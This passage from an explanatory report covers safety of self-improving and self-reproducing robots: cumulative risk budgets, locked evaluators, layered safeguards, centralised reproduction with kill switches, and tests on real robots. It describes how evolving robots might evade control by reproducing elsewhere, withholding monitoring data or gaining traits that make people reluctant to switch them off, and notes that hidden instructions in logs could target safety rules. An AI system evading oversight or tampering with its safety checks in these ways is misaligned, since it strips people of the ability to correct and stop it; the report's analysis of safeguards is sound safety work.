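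The bound holds whether or not the rounds are independent. If they were independent and each carried a risk of exactly 0.1%, the total risk would be 9.5% after 100 rounds and 63% after 1,000, so the problem is not only a weakness of the formula.

At one upgrade a week, the warehouse would take 19 years to reach 1,000 rounds. A fleet that trains a shared policy could plausibly upgrade every 30 seconds and reach that number in about eight hours. Each of these small updates may carry far less risk than a new finger, but the fleet's operators would need evidence of that.

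Rejected upgrades also add to the risk, because a robot can cause harm while testing them. If only one new finger in five passes its test, 100 accepted fingers require 500 trials. At a 0.1% risk of harm per trial, the upper bound on the total risk rises from 10% to 50%.

One solution is to demand more safety in each successive round. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if the permitted error halves every round, the total stays bounded however many rounds follow. To keep the total below 1%, the limit could be 0.5% in the first round, 0.25% in the second, and so on.

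It is hard to prove that later rounds meet the standard. By round 20, the permitted risk would be about one in 100 million. Even if a single lift counted as a full test of a round, the fleet would need more than 300 million lifts without a violation to be 95% confident. At 12,000 lifts a day, that would take 72 years. Reducing the permitted risk more slowly would only postpone the problem.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for safe self-improvement. The total risk must stay finite over endless rounds, and the system must keep accepting useful changes, because a gate that rejects everything would meet the first condition but be useless.

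A risk budget also depends on measuring the right thing. *SGM* (2025), which proposes such a budget for self-modifying software, warns that it can't correct a badly chosen goal or a changed evaluator, and that it doesn't limit how bad the worst failures could be. A system also can't restart the budget once it runs out, because the risks add up. If the warehouse allowed itself a new 1% every January, it would have allowed up to 10% after ten years.

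### Tests and rules that the system cannot edit

The outside evaluator and locked safety rules that Zhou and colleagues require are meant to prevent such lapses. For example, before replacing its verifying part, the warehouse fleet would develop one set of grip programs under the old version and another under the new one, and the outside evaluator would test both. People would set the safety criteria before the test, as Yang and Xu did in the robot-arm study, where the revised improvement method failed its safety criterion.

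Zhou and colleagues also separate the decision to keep an update from permission to use it on real robots. A new grip program might be the best one so far and still be unfit to run near people. They add that instructions hidden in logs or code must not be able to change the safety rules or disable the stop button.

Locking a rule keeps the system from weakening it, but the rule can still go out of date. After the change to narrow fingers, the warehouse's limit of 20 newtons would still apply but would no longer protect the parcels. A limit on pressure would have been better, but nobody can foresee every future body, so people would have to review the rules whenever the bodies changed, which would slow the loop.

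Nguyen and colleagues propose five layers of protection for humanoids:

1. A limit on how much one update can change the robot.
2. A test of the update in a physics simulator or a learned model of the world.
3. A check that essential safety skills have not got worse.
4. A check that the robot's goals still match what its users and operators want.
5. Human power to pause upgrading, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts.

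The first layer could adjust to uncertainty. For example, after a robot receives a new gripper, its predictions about grasping become less reliable, so the system would permit only small changes until the robot had gained experience with the gripper. The third layer matters because an update can improve average performance while removing a rarely used skill, such as stopping safely when a person steps in front of the robot. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces this third layer.

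Restoring earlier software has limits too. As Zhou and colleagues note, it can't repair a broken part. It may also be wrong for a robot's current body, so if the fleet had changed the robots' fingers since that version was used, it would have to test the restored program again.

### Keeping robot reproduction in one place

Eiben and colleagues propose that new robots should come only from one or a few reproduction centres. The people in charge could inspect designs before building them and delete any that fail a safety check. They could also count the robots, limit daily production, test each robot before release, and stop all production with a "kill switch".

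Evolving robots might get around these controls by learning to reproduce elsewhere, which Eiben and colleagues consider very unlikely, or by no longer sharing the data that people use to monitor them. Possible remedies are controlling the supply of an essential ingredient and fitting every robot with a flight recorder. People might also grow fond of robots with big eyes or pleasant sounds and hesitate to switch them off. Selection could favour such features without any robot intending to manipulate anyone.

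A central factory would sharply limit growth. If it made ten robots a week, like the Autonomous Robot Evolution factory, a fleet of 200 could double in each of the first two years. Doubling again in the third would require 800 new robots, but the factory could make only about 520 a year, so growth would then be steady instead of exponential. This limit would be the main safety benefit, but it would also rule out the rapid expansion that makes self-copying robots economically attractive. Binder's point about regulation applies here, since a country that accepted such limits might fall behind one that didn't.

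The other drawback is that evolving robots are most useful where people can't supervise them. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021) suggests that robots could adapt by themselves on seafloors, in caves and on other planets. Mars could still have only one factory, but people could not inspect its robots by hand, and a stop signal from Earth would take about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. It would be safer to breed robots in a mock-up of the destination and send copies of the best design, but those robots could not evolve further if the real conditions turned out to be different.

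Central control of factories would not stop software from spreading between robots. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing the proposals of Müller and colleagues, says that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Such control would be much harder to enforce for programs than for robot bodies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need measurable thresholds to decide when to impose such controls.

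Centralisation could also worsen the danger that Binder describes. A single reproduction centre makes it harder for robots to escape human control, but gives great power to whoever runs the centre.

### Safeguards tested on real robots

Researchers have tested several safeguards on physical machines, according to surveys by Nguyen and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. The table also includes ENPIRE's locked success checks and some proposals that have not been implemented.

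| Safeguard | Test on real robots | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits built into training | A humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles | Whether the limits survive later upgrades |
| Trying only settings predicted to be safe | A quadrotor tuned its controller | Whether the predictions hold after the body changes |
| A filter that allows for camera errors | A Segway blocked unsafe movements | Whether the filter suits a new camera or controller |
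| Protective falling | A full-size humanoid fell at 3 metres per second when pulled by ropes | It limits damage but does not stop a bad update |
| Success checks that the system cannot edit | ENPIRE's coding agents improved real arms under locked checks | The checks measured task success, not overall safety |
| Protecting safety skills from later updates | None on humanoids | Whether it works at all |
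| A reproduction centre with a kill switch | None as a means of containment | Whether evolving robots could get around it |
| Thresholds for regulating evolvable AI | None | Where to set them |

The closest test of safety over time used a method called Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, which penalises changes to important parts of a policy. Zhou and colleagues report that a robot using it adapted to new conditions with less forgetting and kept average safety costs under control. This result is more encouraging than the simulations by Coursey and colleagues, but it covers only the conditions tested, and the robot did not revise its own improvement procedure. Zhou and colleagues found little evidence on whether robots stay safe after such revisions.

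Nguyen and colleagues point out that robot-safety standards are written for machines that keep the behaviour they had when sold. The standards give no clear way to recertify a robot that has changed itself, and it is unclear whether the manufacturer or the operator would be responsible if such a change injured someone.
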